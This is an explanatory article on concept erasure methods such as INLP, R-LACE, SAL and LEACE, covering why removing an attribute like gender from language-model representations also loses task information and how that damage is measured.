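# How Removing a Concept from a Neural Network's Representations Damages Other Information

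## What concept erasure does and why other information can be lost

Concept erasure methods edit a neural network's internal vectors so that a classifier can no longer recover a chosen attribute from them. The attribute might be the gender of the person a text describes, the part of speech of a word, or the language of a comment. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) traces the idea to 2016, when Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender from word vectors. The methods described here are applied after training and leave the network's weights unchanged. A fixed mathematical function, called the eraser, changes each vector before anything else uses it. An ideal eraser would remove only the chosen attribute, but actual erasers usually remove some other information too. This loss has several causes, and a better method cannot fix all of them.

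### Reading gender from a biography

A neural network that processes text turns it into lists of numbers. The list for an input at a given layer is the input's representation (also called an embedding or hidden state). In the base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that much of this research uses, a representation has 768 numbers and can be thought of as a point in a 768-dimensional space. An attribute such as gender tends to show up as a direction in this space, a weighted mixture of many coordinates, rather than as a single coordinate.

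Concept erasure is usually tested on a collection of short biographies. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) searched a public archive of web pages for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, which gave them 397,340 biographies, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. The first sentence supplies the profession label, and the classifier sees only the rest. If a biography begins "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", the classifier has to predict "nurse" from what follows about her degree and her years of experience in patient support. The gender label comes from the pronouns and is binary, a simplification the authors acknowledge. In concept erasure, gender is the target concept, written z, and predicting the profession is the main task, written y.

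To find out whether a representation contains information about gender, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts gender from the representation. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) reports 99.32% accuracy in predicting gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies, compared with 53.52% for always guessing the more common gender.

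Deleting the obvious gender markers from the text does not remove all the information about gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr", and drew a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every profession. A neural classifier still predicted gender correctly 68.2% of the time, against 50% by chance. The remaining clues are spread across ordinary words, which is one reason to edit the vector instead of the text.

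People erase concepts for two main reasons, one of which is fairness. In the test portion of the biographies, 14.6% of the surgeons are women. A classifier based on word counts recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified. A recruiter who relied on it would deepen an existing imbalance. If the vector contained no trace of gender, the classifier would have no basis for this difference.

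The other motive is to learn what a network relies on. A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed, in *Amnesic Probing*, erasing an attribute and checking whether the network gets worse at its task. Their probe could tell from BERT's final vectors whether a word begins a phrase, with 85.12% accuracy against 59.25% for guessing the majority class. Yet erasing that attribute left BERT's accuracy at predicting words almost unchanged, at 94.00% before and 94.21% after. If the eraser also destroys other information, the drop in performance exaggerates how much the network depended on the attribute.

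### What counts as erased

Most erasers aim for linear guardedness. A representation linearly guards gender when no linear classifier, however well trained, predicts gender from it better than a constant guess that ignores the input. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this abstract condition is equivalent to two that anyone can check on a dataset. The average vector of the women's biographies must coincide with the average vector of the men's, and every coordinate must have zero covariance with the gender label. For a two-valued concept it is easy to see that these amount to the same thing. If p is the share of women and z equals 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, then for each coordinate xᵢ

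Cov(xᵢ, z) = p(1 − p) × (average of xᵢ over women − average of xᵢ over men),

which is zero only when the two averages agree.

Giving two groups the same average representation is a modest standard, because the groups can still differ in spread or shape, and a nonlinear classifier can exploit that difference. Simai and Ravfogel (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, write that linear methods offer guarantees only against linear probes, while nonlinear methods erase more in practice but offer no guarantees and often damage useful content.

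Linear erasers achieve guardedness by projection. A projection flattens the space onto a subspace, called its range, and leaves vectors already in that subspace unchanged. The directions it sends to zero form its kernel.

If each biography is a point on a graph, and the average for women lies two units to the right of the average for men at the same height, a projection that makes the averages coincide has to move every point horizontally onto a line through the origin. The horizontal direction is the projection's kernel, and the line is its range. If the line is the vertical axis, the point (3, 4) moves to (0, 4), and the projection is orthogonal because points move at a right angle to the line. If the line instead passes through (1, 2), the same point moves to (2, 4), and the projection is oblique. Both projections make the averages equal and preserve each point's height, but a later layer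 with fixed weights may respond quite differently to (0, 4) and (2, 4).

The same reasoning applies in 768 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues showed that a linear edit produces guardedness exactly when its kernel contains the columns of the cross-covariance matrix, which records how each coordinate varies with each label. For gender, these columns span a single direction, the line from one group's average to the other's. An eraser can therefore guard gender by removing one dimension out of 768, and eighteen part-of-speech tags by removing 17. The condition does not restrict the edit's range, so methods with the same kernel can still differ.

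### Five linear erasers

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method trains a linear classifier to predict gender, then removes the direction the classifier used by projecting the data onto the classifier's nullspace, which contains the directions that don't affect its prediction. It then trains a new classifier on the projected data and repeats the process until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the majority class. Each round removes one dimension when the concept has two values, and the experiment on BERT's vectors of the biographies used 300 rounds.

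*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* introduces relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE), which fixes the size of the kernel in advance, often at a single direction, and finds the kernel through a two-player game. One player adjusts a linear classifier to predict gender from the projected vectors, and the other adjusts the projection to maximize the classifier's error. The method is called "relaxed" because it expands the set of permitted projections to make the game easier to solve.

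Mean projection needs no classifier. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) compute the average vector of each of two groups, then use one orthogonal projection to remove the direction that joins the averages. With more than two groups, the number of projections is one less than the number of groups.

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL) in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*. SAL uses a singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance matrix between representations and concept to rank directions by how strongly the two vary together, then projects the representations orthogonally away from the top few. For a binary concept, this is equivalent to mean projection, as Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) note in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*.

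Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) has the same kernel as SAL when SAL removes every direction that covaries with the concept, but a different range. It first whitens the data, rescaling and decorrelating the coordinates so that the variance is equal in all directions. It then projects orthogonally and reverses the whitening. The result is usually an oblique projection. Belrose and colleagues proved that among all edits of this type that guard the concept, LEACE moves the vectors least in mean squared distance. In the graph-paper example, LEACE slants the line so that a point's new horizontal position is the best linear estimate of its old one, given its height.

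Mean projection, LEACE and SAL (given enough directions) are guaranteed to achieve guardedness on the data used to fit them. On new data, guardedness holds only approximately because the averages differ slightly. He, Li and colleagues (2026) raise this caveat for LEACE in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. INLP and R-LACE search for guardedness, and how close they get varies.

### Why performance falls

Suppose someone erases gender from the biographies and the profession classifier then makes more mistakes. There are three possible reasons.

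The classifier may have used gender itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested for this by removing first names and swapping gendered words such as "he" and "she", leaving the rest of each biography unchanged. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the kind of classifier. In a collection where about 85% of surgeons are men, a classifier gets more answers right by treating "he" as mild evidence for "surgeon", and it loses those correct answers when gender is erased. People who erase gender for fairness want this loss, and amnesic probing is designed to measure it.

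Information about profession may also be statistically inseparable from gender. Suppose a representation records only whether a person is a surgeon or a nurse. Because most surgeons are men and most nurses are women, the average vector for men differs from the average for women, and making the averages equal requires deleting the difference between surgeons and nurses. Real representations contain more information, so the loss is partial, but no eraser can avoid the conflict when concept and task are correlated. He et al. proved that, in the two-valued case, an eraser that makes the concept linearly unreadable across the whole population must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the concept linearly readable among people who share a task label. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* considers the stricter goal of blocking every classifier, linear or not. It shows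 that, for representations with finitely many possible values, the edited vector can retain at most the information that the original holds beyond the concept.

Finally, the eraser may have removed or distorted more than it needed to, by deleting too many directions or displacing the vectors within the remaining dimensions. It may also have deleted features that merely correlate with the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) argues that a trained probe can hardly avoid using such features, and an eraser that deletes whatever the probe used will delete them too.

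The biographies are a fairly clear example of such excess. In a comparison by Ravfogel and colleagues, a classifier on BERT's unedited vectors identified the right profession 79.14% of the time. Removing one direction with R-LACE lowered gender accuracy to 52.48% and profession accuracy to 78.86%. INLP took roughly 100 directions to lower gender accuracy to 53.21%, and profession accuracy fell to 71.94%. Both methods reduced a linear probe's predictions of gender to about the level of guessing, so about 6.9 of the 7.2 points of profession accuracy lost with INLP were unnecessary for that purpose. INLP did narrow the gap in recognition rates between men and women slightly more, from 0.145 to 0.099, compared with 0.109 for R-LACE.

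A better eraser can avoid this excess, but it cannot preserve answers that depended on gender or information about the profession that is inseparable from gender. A single accuracy figure combines all of these losses. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the biographies, profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, but we can't tell from those figures how much each kind of loss contributed. Refitting the profession classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1%, so part of the loss came from using the old weights on the new vectors. But the gap in recognition rates, which erasure had cut from 0.198 to 0.084, rose again to 0.158, and some of the regained accuracy may well have come from using gender indirectly.

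Comparing figures across papers is even riskier. On BERT's vectors of these biographies, INLP lowered profession accuracy by 5.7 points in the original experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues, 7.2 in the comparison with R-LACE, and 11 in the comparison by Shao and colleagues. The set-ups differ in the number of rounds, among other things. When the original experiments used word counts instead of BERT's vectors, accuracy rose after INLP, from 78.2% to 80.1%.

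Separating the causes takes additional experiments, such as one that Elazar and colleagues ran on BERT. After erasing an attribute, they gave the model its correct value as an extra input and trained the last layer to use it. If the model had lost only the attribute, performance should recover. For syntactic dependency labels, which mark a word's grammatical role in its sentence, INLP had removed 738 directions, and word prediction accuracy had fallen from 94.12% to 7.05%. Restoring the labels raised it to only 73.78%. They concluded that INLP had removed unrelated features along with the labels, in part because it had removed so many directions.

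## What must be lost when the concept and the task are correlated

The amount of task information an eraser must remove along with a correlated concept depends on how strong the correlation is and how strictly we define erasure. We can calculate the loss in a made-up representation with just two coordinates.

### One coordinate for gender and one for profession

Let z be +1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and let y be +1 for a surgeon and −1 for a nurse, with equal numbers of each. The correlation r between the two labels is then the share of people whose labels agree (male surgeons and female nurses) minus the share whose labels disagree. At r = 0.8, 90% agree. The representation is

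x₁ = z + noise, x₂ = y + noise,

where the two noise terms are independent of each other and of the labels, and each has variance 1.

Deleting x₁ leaves some gender information in x₂, which tracks profession, because profession is correlated with gender. The covariance of x₁ with z is 1, and the covariance of x₂ with z is r. *LEACE* proves that a linear edit guards gender only if it sends this pair of covariances to zero, so the eraser has to remove the direction (1, r). At r = 0, this direction is the gender axis. At r = 0.8, it leans 39 degrees towards the profession axis, so removing it also removes part of the task information.

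Removing one direction out of two leaves a single number per person, s = x₂ − r·x₁. LEACE and SAL place this number along different directions, but that makes no difference to a newly fitted predictor.

Before erasure, the covariances of x₁ and x₂ with y are r and 1, each coordinate has variance 2, and their covariance with each other is r. The standard regression formula then gives the share of the variance in y that the best linear predictor explains:

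before erasure: 2 / (4 − r²).

After erasure the predictor has only s to work with. The covariance of s with y is 1 − r², and its variance is 2 + 2r² − 2r² = 2, so the share becomes

after erasure: (1 − r²)² / 2.

| Correlation r | People whose labels agree | Variance in y explained before | Variance in y explained after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.60 | 0.06 |

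Erasing gender does not reduce performance on profession prediction when the two are uncorrelated, but at r = 0.8 it eliminates nearly all of it. The values in the "before" column also rise with the correlation because gender becomes more useful for predicting profession, so there is more performance to lose.

The collapse occurs because s equals y − 0.8z plus noise. The two terms nearly cancel for the 90% of people whose labels agree, leaving a signal of 0.2, but add up to 1.8 for the 10% whose labels disagree. If the noise follows a bell curve, a classifier that predicts profession from the sign of s is right for 56% of the first group and 92% of the second. Before erasure, the best linear predictor was instead more accurate for people who fit the stereotype (91%) than for those who did not (64%).

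If the eraser fitted at r = 0.8 is applied to a balanced population, in which gender and profession are unrelated, the covariance of s with y is 1 and the variance of s is 2 + 0.64 × 2 = 3.28. A refitted predictor then explains 1/3.28, or about 0.30, of the variance in profession. The erased vectors therefore still help to distinguish surgeons from nurses, and much of the fall from 0.60 to 0.06 came from losing gender as a proxy for profession. A predictor fitted to the unedited vectors at r = 0.8 also does worse on the balanced population, explaining 0.37 of the variance instead of 0.60, because it relied on gender.

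But some of the loss is real. On balanced data, x₂ alone explains 0.50, and the erased representation explains 0.20 less. The eraser has mixed 0.8·x₁ into the profession coordinate, which adds only noise when gender does not predict profession.

An eraser that works within each profession would avoid this. Among people of the same profession, men and women differ on average only in x₁, so this eraser removes x₁ and leaves x₂ alone. Profession then keeps its 0.50 at every r. But gender remains readable across the whole population, through profession. At r = 0.8, a linear predictor explains 0.32 of the variance in gender from x₂. This is a minimal example of the tradeoff between preserving profession and removing gender that He, Li and colleagues proved unavoidable.

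### The limit for a perfect eraser

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses quantities from information theory to give a limit that holds for every eraser, including nonlinear ones. The entropy H(X) of a variable X measures its uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip, for example, has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(X|A) is the uncertainty that remains about X once A is known, and the mutual information I(X;A) is how much knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other.

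Write A for the concept, X for the original representation and X′ for the edited one. The paper assumes that X has finitely many possible values and that no value occurs in more than one concept group, so that the original vector fully reveals the concept. The eraser sees only the vector, never the concept label. Under that last condition, the information that the edited vector carries about the original splits into two parts:

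I(X′;X) = I(X′;A) + I(X′;X|A).

The first part is leakage, the information about the concept. The second is information about everything else, and it can't exceed H(X|A). Perfect erasure makes the first part zero, so the edited vector can hold at most H(X|A) bits about the original. An eraser reaches this maximum when the edited vector and the concept together determine the original exactly.

For erasers that leave some leakage, the paper borrows a construction from earlier work on privacy by Flavio Calmon and colleagues and calls it the erasure funnel. For each amount u of information that an eraser must retain about the original, the funnel ε(u) is the smallest leakage that any eraser can achieve. It lies between two bounds:

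max(0, u − H(X|A)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u × I(A;X) / H(X).

The lower bound on leakage is zero until the retained information reaches H(X|A), the most that can be kept under perfect erasure. Beyond that point, every further bit retained requires at least one more bit of leakage. The upper bound is a straight line. A crude eraser achieves it by passing the whole vector through with some fixed probability and outputting a blank otherwise, so retained information and leakage rise in proportion. The inequality makes this line only an upper limit on the minimum leakage, although the paper's prose treats it as the minimum itself. A well-designed eraser can leak far less.

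The paper's condition for an eraser to reach H(X|A) without leaking anything is that the groups have the same distribution up to relabelling. This means that every group has the same number of possible vectors and the same list of probabilities, though the vectors themselves differ. The eraser then maps each group's vectors one-to-one onto a common set of outputs so that each output has the same probability in every group, and the output therefore carries no information about the group.

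If the probabilities don't match, perfect erasure is still possible, but the eraser has to map different vectors from one group to the same output, so it retains less information than the limit. Finding the best such mapping is computationally hard, so the paper uses an approximate search. In its synthetic experiments on points sampled in three dimensions, the resulting eraser reached the limit when the group distributions matched and fell below it when they didn't. INLP and LEACE retained a lot of information in the same tests, but a nonlinear classifier could still predict the concept from their outputs.

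In this paper, "utility" means information about the whole input, not usefulness for a task. Under the paper's assumptions, the unavoidable loss is H(X) − H(X|A), which equals the entropy of the concept. For a balanced two-valued concept, that is one bit, which is very little for a vector of 768 numbers, but the task may need it.

An eraser can be optimal by the paper's measure and still be useless for the task. Suppose a representation records only gender and profession, with 90% agreement between them. It holds 1.47 bits, of which 1 is for gender and 0.47 is for profession once gender is known. Of the men, 90% are surgeons and 10% are nurses. Of the women, 90% are nurses and 10% are surgeons. Because the two distributions match up to relabelling, an eraser can make its output independent of gender and retain the full 0.47 bits, the most that perfect erasure permits. It does this by mapping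 male surgeons and female nurses to one symbol, "typical", and everyone else to another, "untypical". But 90% of surgeons and 90% of nurses receive the symbol "typical", so the output contains no information about profession.

### The limit for a task

The same argument gives a limit for the task itself. Let T be any output computed from a perfectly erased representation, and so independent of A. The information it carries about the task label Y cannot exceed the information it carries about Y and A together, and because it carries none about A,

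I(T;Y) ≤ I(T;Y|A) ≤ H(Y|A).

An output that is independent of gender can contain at most H(Y|A) bits of information about profession, where H(Y|A) is the uncertainty about profession (Y) that remains once gender (A) is known. For two balanced binary labels that agree 90% of the time, this limit is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits. Fully specifying the profession takes 1 bit, so more than half of the information must be lost. At 75% agreement the limit is 0.81 bits, and at full agreement it is zero.

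The best output for this task carries only 0.20 bits, less than half of 0.47. It gives the profession of one person in five and a blank for the rest, labeling 10% of the men and 10% of the women as surgeons, and the same percentages as nurses. To do this, it names the profession of every male nurse and female surgeon, but of only one in nine male surgeons and female nurses. Naming more male surgeons or female nurses would make the output differ between the sexes.

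Someone who receives this output and guesses whenever it is blank is right 60% of the time. No method whose predictions are independent of gender can do better. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that when predictions are independent of group membership, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates, meaning the shares of each group that truly have the positive label. Suppose a classifier labels the same share q of men and of women as surgeons. Since 90% of the men and 10% of the women are surgeons, its error rate is at least |0.9 − q| for men and at least |q − 0.1| for women. These sum to at least 0.8 for any q, so with groups of equal size the average error is at least 40%.

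The bound counts both groups equally, whatever their size, so overall error can be small even when the error for a minority is large, as Zhao and Gordon point out. If women made up 5% of the population in this example, a classifier could label 90% of each group as surgeons, make no mistakes about men, and be wrong about 80% of the women. Its overall error would be 4%.

Correlation with one part of a representation need not ruin the rest. Simai and Ravfogel tested this with artificial data whose content had three independent coordinates. They built a four-valued concept from the first coordinate plus noise, varying the dependence between them from none to complete. They then passed content and concept through a fixed random network to produce 16-dimensional vectors. For each of nine levels of dependence, they trained a nonlinear eraser. Its output had to keep enough information to rebuild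 the original vector when combined with the concept label, while a penalty pushed that output towards independence from the concept.

A nonlinear probe's accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected by chance at every setting, and the two coordinates unrelated to the concept remained almost perfectly recoverable. Only the first coordinate lost information, and it lost only what it shared with the concept. The loss was gradual, and most of the coordinate's information survived up to about the middle of the range of settings.

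Researchers rarely know what information a concept and a task share in real text, though they can sometimes estimate it roughly. In a separate experiment on toxic language, Simai and Ravfogel grouped prompts into 20 topics by similarity of meaning and found that the topic alone predicted whether a prompt was toxic 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An eraser that leaves the topic intact therefore leaves toxicity predictable with at least that accuracy.

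### Why linear guarding can escape the limit

LEACE and the other linear erasers only have to equalise averages, so the cap of H(Y|A) does not apply to them. How far this demand can be from full independence becomes clear when we remove the noise from the two-coordinate example, so that x₁ = z and x₂ = y. With r = 0.8, the number that survives erasure is s = y − 0.8z, and it has four possible values:

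| | Value of s | Share of that gender |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 0.2 | 90% |
| Male nurse | −1.8 | 10% |
| Female nurse | −0.2 | 90% |
| Female surgeon | 1.8 | 10% |

The average for men is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0, and the average for women is also 0, so the representation linearly guards gender. But s is positive for every surgeon and negative for every nurse, so a linear classifier still identifies the profession without error. That is one bit of information, well over the cap of 0.47. No other information is lost either, because anyone who knows the four values can also tell gender from s.

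A threshold on s set by hand at zero still guesses gender correctly 90% of the time, even though no linear classifier beats a constant guess in the sense that *LEACE* defines. *LEACE* scores classifiers by convex loss functions instead of by accuracy. These functions, which include cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, penalise a confident mistake more heavily than a hesitant one. The few male nurses and female surgeons have values of s nine times as large as everyone else's, on the wrong side of zero for their gender, and they exactly offset the many small successes. A logistic regression trained to predict gender from s therefore learns a weight of zero.

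The apparent damage to the task also depends on the choice of score. In the noiseless example, the variance in profession that a linear predictor explains falls from 1 to 0.36, while the accuracy of the best linear classifier stays at 100%. With noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, accuracy falls to about 60%. So the damage from linear erasure depends on both the correlation between the two labels and how cleanly the representation encodes them. This may partly explain why researchers find a milder trade-off in stronger models.

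### Tweets with a controlled imbalance

Ravfogel and colleagues varied the correlation in real text in their original INLP experiments of 2020. They used tweets labelled by sentiment, happy or sad according to the emoji, and by dialect, African American English or Standard American English. They treated dialect as a stand-in for race. Every version of the dataset had equal numbers of happy and sad tweets and equal numbers in each dialect, but the share of each dialect within each sentiment changed. At a ratio of 0.7, African American English made up 70% of the happy tweets and 30% of the sad ones.

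DeepMoji, a network trained to predict the emojis in tweets, turned each tweet into a vector, and a small classifier learned to predict sentiment from that vector. Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to the hidden layer of this classifier and refitted its last layer. Shao and colleagues later repeated the experiment with INLP and with their own method, SAL, removing two directions. Dialect and sentiment were uncorrelated in their test tweets, whatever the ratio in training. The table gives the sentiment accuracy in both experiments.

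| Ratio | Original, unedited | Original, INLP | Repeat, unedited | Repeat, INLP | Repeat, SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

In the original experiment, INLP lowered accuracy by one point when dialect and sentiment were unrelated, and by 17 points at a ratio of 0.8. This change is in the direction predicted by the two-coordinate example. As expected, the unedited classifier became more accurate and less fair as the ratio rose. The gap between the two dialect groups in the rate of correctly recognised sentiment grew from 0.19 to 0.45. INLP reduced the gap at the highest ratio to 0.15.

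Several details suggest that the correlation does not account for the full 17-point loss. Even if predictions had to be fully independent of dialect, which is a stricter demand than INLP makes, Zhao and Gordon's theorem would allow a classifier with perfect information about sentiment to reach 80% accuracy at a ratio of 0.7 and 70% at 0.8. Accuracy after INLP was 66% and 67%, respectively, which is close to the limit at 0.8 but 14 points below it at 0.7. We can't attribute all of that gap to INLP, because DeepMoji's vectors are far from perfect for predicting sentiment even without any imbalance.

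The procedure should also have protected sentiment to some extent. In each round, Ravfogel and colleagues trained the dialect classifier on tweets of a single sentiment, chosen at random, so that it could not use sentiment to tell the dialects apart. They did this because a dataset can be guarded as a whole while a subgroup within it is not. This kind of eraser leaves the task untouched in the two-coordinate example but did not in the experiment, and the number of rounds is a likely reason. They describe their choice of that number as somewhat arbitrary, and they report that at a ratio of 0.8 the first 180 rounds greatly narrowed the gap with little harm to accuracy, which fell more in the later rounds.

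The repeat supports this reading. SAL lost no accuracy at any ratio and still cut the gap between the dialect groups from 0.40 to 0.18 at the highest ratio. INLP also lost no accuracy up to a ratio of 0.7, but then dropped to 0.52, barely better than chance. When Shao and colleagues gave the erasers only 5,000 tweets with dialect labels, INLP lowered accuracy from 0.76 to 0.57 even at a ratio of 0.5, where dialect and the task were uncorrelated.

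### A fact about the world or about the sample

In the table's unedited columns, as the imbalance in training grew, accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.84 in the original experiment but fell from 0.76 to 0.72 in the repeat. The rise suggests that the original test tweets shared the imbalance of the training tweets, so relying on dialect improved accuracy. On balanced tweets, relying on dialect reduced it. Whether erasing dialect destroys useful information or removes a harmful reliance on dialect therefore depends on which test set better resembles the tweets the classifier will be used on.

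A balanced test is clearly the right one here, because the researchers created the correlation themselves by choosing which tweets to include. A loss that appears only on tweets with the same artificial mix doesn't matter to anyone who wants to recognise sentiment in general.

For most other data the answer is open to dispute. If two groups really differ in how often they have the positive label, then balancing the test set hides a loss of accuracy that will appear when the model is used. Zhao and Gordon take this view of base rates and mention criminal justice as a setting where the difference, and therefore the forced error, could be large. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) also attributes the damage to the requirement that predictions be independent of the group. It presents equal error rates across groups as an alternative, which a perfect classifier satisfies even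 when base rates differ.

The opposing view is that a measured base rate seldom just describes the world. The small share of women among the surgeons in the biographies reflects who becomes a surgeon, who has a biography on a public web page in the expected format, and arguably past decisions that a fair classifier should not repeat. Even the 71.4% link between topic and toxicity comes from a selected sample, since Simai and Ravfogel dropped all prompts with mid-range toxicity scores and balanced the two classes.

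The guarantee of linear guardedness holds only for a population with the same correlation as the eraser's training sample. In the two-coordinate example with noise, an eraser fitted at r = 0.8 subtracts 0.8·x₁ from x₂ to cancel the gender information that profession carries. In a balanced population, profession carries no gender information, so the subtraction introduces some with the opposite sign, and a linear predictor can explain about 0.20 of the variance in gender. An eraser fitted on balanced data removes only x₁, so if gender and profession have a correlation of 0.8 in use, the remaining coordinate explains 0.32 of the variance in gender. Ravfogel and colleagues say that INLP similarly requires training data that is large and drawn from the same distribution as the data the classifier will be used on, and add that this is hard to achieve in practice.

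## How the damage is measured

The same edit can look harmless or destructive depending on how researchers measure the damage. They can compare the vectors before and after the edit, test a classifier that takes them as input, or run the whole network.

### Distance moved and covariance kept

The simplest measure is the mean squared distance between the original and edited vectors, the average of ‖r(x) − x‖², where r(x) is the edited version of x. It requires no task labels, which is useful when the representation's later uses are unknown. LEACE minimises this distance among linear edits that guard the concept. *LEACE* proves that the same edit is also optimal for every other distance that comes from an inner product. One of these, the Mahalanobis distance, measures movement relative to the variance in each direction. On that scale, LEACE's mean squared distance equals the number of dimensions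 it removes.

Plain distance measures how far the vectors move, regardless of what information the movement destroys. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 100 and is irrelevant to the task, while another has a variance of 0.01 and completely determines the answer. Deleting the second coordinate ruins the task but gives a distance of only 0.01, whereas deleting the first does no harm and gives a distance of 100.

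*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) compared two erasers that moved vectors of Swiss court rulings about equally far. One removed the directions of greatest variance, and the other used directions learned by an auxiliary network. In a search for the same ruling in another language, the ruling appeared among the top ten results 88.2% of the time with the variance-based eraser and 91.4% with the other. On summaries of US Supreme Court cases, with a different embedding model, the variance-based eraser did better, at 73.5% against 71.3%.

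A more targeted measure is the share of task covariance that survives. If P is the eraser's matrix, this share is

‖P Cov(x, y)‖ / ‖Cov(x, y)‖.

Holstege and colleagues report that LEACE and SAL remove a significant part of the covariance between the representations and the task labels when the concept and the task are strongly correlated. They designed an erasure method, SPLICE, that preserves all of it.

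But an edit can keep all of the task covariance and still lose information about the task. In the two-coordinate example at r = 0.8, the task covariance is (0.8, 1), and the eraser must remove the direction (1, 0.8). An orthogonal projection keeps 22% of the task covariance, while SPLICE keeps 100%. A newly fitted predictor explains the same 6% of the variance in profession in both cases, because both edits leave only the number s = x₂ − 0.8x₁. SPLICE restores the covariance by stretching s, which also stretches the noise and raises the total variance of the vectors from 4 to about 25. A high retained share means that the task signal is still where an unchanged later layer reads it, but it may be much harder to separate from noise.

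### Frozen and refitted accuracy

Researchers measure main-task accuracy in two ways. In a frozen evaluation, they train a classifier on the original vectors and test it on the edited ones. In a refitted evaluation, they train a new classifier on the edited vectors. The LEACE results on the biographies show how much this choice matters.

| | Unedited | LEACE, frozen | LEACE, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
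| Profession accuracy | 79.3% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Gender gap in true positive rates | 0.198 | 0.084 | 0.158 |

The true positive rate (TPR) for a profession is the share of its members whom the classifier recognises. To get a single gap for all 28 professions, Belrose and colleagues take the root mean square of the differences between women and men:

gap = √[ (1/28) × Σ (TPR for women − TPR for men)² ].

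Squaring the gaps stops those that favour women from cancelling those that favour men, but it also hides which group is worse off. Belrose and colleagues therefore correlate each profession's gap with the share of women in that profession. This correlation fell from 0.867 to 0.392 after erasure, so the remaining gaps followed the existing gender imbalance much less closely.

Refitting recovered 0.8 of the 2 lost points of accuracy but undid about 65% of the reduction in the gap. The erasure looks almost harmless if only refitted accuracy is reported, and the frozen gap alone greatly overstates how fair a system will be if someone later retrains it on the same vectors.

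The gap can return even with linear guardedness, because male and female surgeons can still have different average vectors. A new classifier trained on imbalanced professions can treat the two groups differently.

Refitted tests also fail to detect some distortions. Holstege and colleagues proved that if two projections have the same kernel, linear classifiers refitted on their outputs without regularisation make identical predictions, provided the training loss has a unique minimum. An invertible linear map converts one set of edited vectors into the other, and the new classifier can absorb that map into its weights. Such a test therefore cannot distinguish LEACE from SAL or SPLICE, however differently they distort the remaining dimensions. Regularisation breaks the equivalence because it penalises the large weights a classifier needs when an eraser has shrunk the useful signal.

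Frozen tests detect this distortion, but they measure it together with the loss of information. They suit a language model whose later layers will stay unchanged. If the edited vectors will be passed to a new classifier, the refitted result is more relevant.

### A test set without the correlation

The measured damage depends as much on the composition of the test set as on the choice of classifier. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group defined by a task label and a concept value, such as male nurses or female surgeons. Researchers often compute it on a test set in which the task and the concept are uncorrelated. The following results are for the noisy two-coordinate example at r = 0.8, with the predictor refitted after erasure.

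| | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when 90% of labels agree | 89% | 60% |
| Accuracy on a balanced test set | 78% | 74% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 64% | 56% |

The same edit lowers the score by 29 points on data with the original correlation between gender and profession, but by only 4 on balanced data. Most of the 29 points had come from using gender as a proxy for profession. The group with the worst score also changes, from people who don't fit the stereotype to those who do.

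Holstege and colleagues applied this design to the biographies. They made smaller training sets with progressively stronger correlations between being a professor and being male, then tested on a set in which the two were uncorrelated. As the training correlation increased, SPLICE's advantage over LEACE and SAL grew in both average and worst-group accuracy. The theorem that would make the methods perform equally did not apply, because the classifier had been refitted with regularisation.

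Worst-group accuracy requires labels for both the task and the concept, and it can be noisy. With 100 people in a group, the standard error of the group's accuracy can be as large as 5 percentage points. The lowest of several noisy estimates also tends to fall below the true minimum.

### Control concepts, damage budgets and coverage

An eraser that preserves the main task may still damage other information. To check for this, researchers choose control concepts, which are labelled attributes that should survive the edit, and train probes for them before and after it. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) use profession as a control when they erase gender, and the helpfulness of a response as a control when they erase its safety.

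The experiments on photographs of faces use two sets of controls for each erased attribute: the five attributes most correlated with it and the five least correlated. For "male", the most correlated controls include wearing lipstick and heavy makeup. Some loss on these may be unavoidable, for the reasons given in the previous section. A loss on the least correlated attributes is stronger evidence of careless editing.

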